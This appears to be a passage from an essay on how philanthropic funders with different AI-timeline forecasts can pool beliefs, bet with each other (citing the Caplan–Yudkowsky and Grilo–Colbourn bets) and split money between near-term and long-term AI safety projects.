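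AI timelines can produce the same pattern. Suppose a law would put governments in charge of advanced AI for eight years and then hand control to companies. The fast funder wants governments to be in charge when AI arrives, and the slow funder wants companies to be. Each values her preferred outcome at 1, the opposite outcome at −1 and the present rules at 0, and campaigning for the law would cost each of them 0.2. The fast funder thinks there is an 80% chance that AI arrives within the eight years, so she expects to gain 0.80 − 0.20 − 0.2, or 0.40. The slow funder thinks AI will probably arrive later and expects to gain 0.37. Both therefore support the campaign, although each must pay for it and, whenever AI arrives, the law will benefit one of them exactly as much as it harms the other.

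This is why it is hard to combine people's beliefs and values at the same time. The law is worth about 0.38 if a planner averages the two expected gains, but −0.2 if she averages the beliefs and the values separately and calculates the expected gain from those averages. Mongin published a theorem in 1995 that generalises the problem. Under certain technical conditions, a planner who maximises expected value and respects every unanimous strict preference has to copy one person's beliefs or one person's values. If she must also respect unanimous indifference, no consistent rule exists.

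Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, reply that the planner should ignore unanimity of this kind. They describe two men who both want to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. The average of their values is −2 whoever wins, so their agreement is a poor reason to hold the duel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the Pareto principle only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of each option's outcomes. They prove that the group's probabilities must then be a weighted average of its members' probabilities, and its values a weighted sum of its members' values.

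The theorem supports averaging probabilities, the pooling rule that also looked best on accuracy. But it doesn't determine the weights, or even rule out negative ones. The two funders in the numerical example value every outcome alike and disagree only about dates, so averaging their forecasts never overrules anything they agree on, whatever the weights. The planner still has to decide whether the fast forecaster deserves more than 76% of the weight, the threshold for switching projects. If nobody can agree on weights, *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) describes a group that keeps a set of weighted averages, so the planner faces ambiguity again.

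Averaging can also go badly wrong when people have private evidence. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, from which two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Suppose that 90% of the balls are black and both people draw white. Each will think it 90% likely that the two balls differ in colour, so the average of their opinions will also be 90%. But an observer who hears both opinions can work out that both people drew white, so the balls match. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related criticism of the 2004 theorem, because its condition can force the group to contradict what all its members would prefer after sharing their information. If one funder has seen an unreleased model and another has seen a laboratory's accounts, they should share this evidence before anyone averages their forecasts.

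### The no-betting condition

Some decisions, such as whether to go to war, have to be made for everyone at once, but funders with separate budgets can trade when both expect to gain. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, ask when an outsider should approve of such trades. They require that everyone involved prefer the trade given their own beliefs, and that some single belief, which nobody needs to hold, would make all of them prefer it.

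They compare two trades. In the first, Ann and Bill bet a dollar each on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two-thirds and Bill thinks it is one-third, so both expect to gain. But no shared probability would let both expect to gain, so the bet fails the test. In the second, Agnes offers an investor, Barry, half the profits of her start-up if he puts up the $1 million it needs. The company will earn $10 million if it succeeds. Agnes thinks its chance of success is 90% and Barry thinks it is 30%, but he would gain on average at any chance above one in six. Both would expect to gain under either person's estimate, so the deal passes.

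The law on control of AI fails. The fast funder gains from the campaign only if the chance of arrival within eight years is above 60%, and the slow funder gains only if that chance is below 40%.

### A compromise over time

Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, work out a compromise between the climate economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus, who discount the welfare of future people by 0.1% and 1.5% a year. Largely because of this difference, Stern's estimate of the harm from an extra ton of carbon dioxide is more than ten times Nordhaus's. Heal and Millner treat the rates as ethical judgements on which reasonable people can differ. They imagine dividing the world's consumption so that impatient people get more of it early and patient people get more of it later, until nobody can gain without someone else losing. The group's discount rate after *t*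 years is then

ρ(t) = Σ ρᵢ × (wᵢe^(−ρᵢt))^(1/θ) / Σ (wᵢe^(−ρᵢt))^(1/θ).

Here ρᵢ is each person's rate, wᵢ is the weight on that person, and θ is the curvature parameter from the Ramsey rule. With equal weights and θ at 2, the rate is 0.80% today, 0.56% in 100 years and 0.38% in 200 years, and it eventually falls to Stern's 0.1%.

If money is useless once AI arrives, a hazard rate reduces the value of later spending just as impatience does. If we replace the discount rates with the two forecasters' hazard rates and set θ to 1, the formula gives 11.5% now and 6.5% after eight years. These equal the hazard rates of the pooled planner who learns from each year that passes without AI.

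Funders with separate budgets also end up with the fast funder doing most of the early spending and the slow funder most of the later spending. If returns to each year's spending are logarithmic, the fast funder spends 20% of her remaining money a year and the slow funder spends 3%. With equal budgets, the fast funder does 87% of the spending at first, and the slow funder overtakes her after about 11 years. But the precedent of people with different discount rates applies only partly, because evidence can refute a hazard rate but not a discount rate. Giving impatient people more of the early consumption satisfies a legitimate preference, while giving the fast funder more of the early budget is a waste if her forecast is wrong.

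Groups can also vote. *Discounting by committee* (Millner and Heal, 2018) models a series of committees that each decide how much of a public asset to consume before handing over to the next. If each committee averages its members' preferences, today's committee will want the patient members to have more influence over consumption in 50 years than over consumption now. But the committee that meets in 50 years will give everyone their original weights and depart from that plan. Each committee makes the best choice it can given what later committees will do, but considers the result inefficient. If the committees hold a majority vote every time, they carry out the median member's plan, and a majority always prefers that to the result of averaging. In a survey of economists that Millner and Heal use, the median discount rate was 0.53% and the mean was 1.15%.

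A foundation would have the same problem if it permanently reserved half its board seats for forecasters with short timelines and half for those with long ones. The inconsistency disappears if the board instead updates the weight on each view by Bayes's rule after each year in which the forecast AI doesn't arrive, because each view then gets the weight that today's board planned for it. Two funders with equal votes can't settle their disagreement by voting, because they would tie.

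### Why both sides expect to gain from a bet

Although the fast and slow funders disagree, no odds would make the fast funder want a bet in which the slow funder pays her if AI arrives within five years. She would receive her winnings when it was too late to build safeguards, and perhaps when everyone was dead or so rich that the money hardly mattered.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a way to bet on the end of the world, in which the optimist pays first and the pessimist pays back more if the world survives. Caplan had already made such a bet with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to his 2017 Econlib post, he paid Yudkowsky $100 for a promise of $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Greg Colbourn, who also expects AI to cause a catastrophe soon, later took $250 from Caplan on similar terms.

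These bets are about extinction, but two funders could use the same contract to bet on when AI will arrive. Suppose the slow funder gives the fast funder one unit now, and the fast funder agrees to repay two units from later income if AI has not arrived in five years. The fast funder thinks there is a 37% chance she will have to repay, so her expected cost is 0.74 units. The slow funder thinks there is an 86% chance and expects to get back 1.72 units. Ignoring interest, both expect to gain if the agreed repayment is between 1.16 and 2.72 units.

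The trade's overall value depends on what the funders care about. If each cares only about her own budget, the trade is a pure bet and fails the no-betting condition, because on any shared forecast one funder expects to lose what the other expects to gain. But suppose both care about how well AI goes and can start either project in year five with the same lags and values. The trade then moves money into the near-term project now and twice as much into the long-term project later if AI hasn't arrived. Counting the effects on both projects, each unit handed over adds 0.17 on the fast forecast and 1.44 on the slow one. The trade is worthwhile to both funders on either forecast, so it passes the condition.

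The terms of such bets can be a poor guide to people's forecasts. Caplan saw his bet with Yudkowsky mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, because at that rate he could have doubled his money by 2030 without betting. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a bet in which Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. In return, Colbourn agreed to pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028, which is equivalent to a real interest rate of about 21% a year. Colbourn said he was about 50% confident he would never have to pay, but that his main motive was to signal how seriously he took the risk. He thought money for PauseAI now was worth far more than twice as much money in 2028, so he could reasonably have accepted these terms even if he expected to repay.

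### Contracts that pay in time

Prepayment gets the money to the pessimist in time but leaves the optimist with the risk of default. Grilo calculated that he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised payment to do as well as he would by investing the money in shares, and he expected about 90%. A lender worried about default would normally ask for collateral. But a commenter on Grilo's post pointed out that if the fast funder has to lock up two units to borrow one, she has less to spend before AI arrives than if she had never made the bet. So collateral helps only if it is something she was going to keep anyway. One reader offered to secure a bet against the value of a building, though Colbourn had heard that a contract secured on his house might be unenforceable.

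Another commenter thought Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. A foundation with a large endowment would get a loan more easily, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that long-term real interest rates were low when they wrote in 2023. If the foundation can borrow cheaply, it doesn't need a sceptic to bet with.

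Funders can also bet on something that should happen well before AI arrives, such as METR measuring a time horizon of several working weeks. The winner would then still have time to use the money, and neither side would have to pay first. But the funder who expects AI later may also expect long time horizons and think a bottleneck will delay AI anyway, so the bet may not test what they disagree about.

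They could trade effort instead of money. Both could support near-term work for five years and then, if AI hasn't arrived, switch to long-term work. The slow funder would refuse a one-for-one swap for the same reason she would refuse an interest-free loan. She would want at least 1.16 units of later effort for each unit she gave up now.

### One funder's share of the whole

With square-root returns, as before, the fast funder would want 19% of all the money to go to the long-term project, and the slow funder would want 98%. But the fast funder sees that the slow funder is already giving the long-term project half of the total, so she gives it nothing. The slow funder likewise gives nothing to the near-term project, so the money is again split evenly.

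On the equal-weight average, this split loses only 4% of the expected value, compared with 23% under constant returns. But the split depends on how much money each funder has, not on how good her forecast is. If the fast funder had 80% of the money, the near-term project would get 80% of it.

Funders who choose separately can also miss projects that both would prefer to the even split. Suppose that better evaluation of AI systems would be worth 1.1 on the fast forecast and 1.8 on the slow one, with constant returns. Neither funder would pay for it alone, because the fast funder expects 1.23 from safeguards and the slow funder expects 2.36 from a new research field. But if both put all their money into evaluation, the fast funder would expect 1.1 instead of the 0.92 she expects from the even split, and the slow funder would expect 1.8 instead of 1.36. Each would still be tempted to fund her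 own favourite and let the other pay for evaluation, so they would need to make their grants conditional on each other's.

Small donors do best by filling gaps in the community's portfolio, and the whole community loses if they all copy the ideal portfolio instead. Suppose a large foundation has 60% of the money and puts all of it into the near-term project. Many small donors, who have the other 40%, weight the two forecasts equally. With square-root returns, they correctly conclude that 77% of all the money should go to the long-term project. If each of them divides her own money in that proportion, the long-term project gets only 31% of the total. If they instead take the foundation's grants as given, they will all give everything to the long-term project. It then gets 40%, and the expected value of the community's portfolio rises by about 5%.

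Small donors can overcorrect if they all respond at once. Suppose 20% of the money is already committed, split equally between the near-term and long-term projects, and the donors who hold the other 80% see that the long-term project has less than its ideal share. If they all give everything to that project without knowing each other's plans, it ends up with 90%. The loss is less than 2% of the expected value here, and the donors can avoid it by announcing their grants in turn, so the last donors can see that the near-term project is now short of money.
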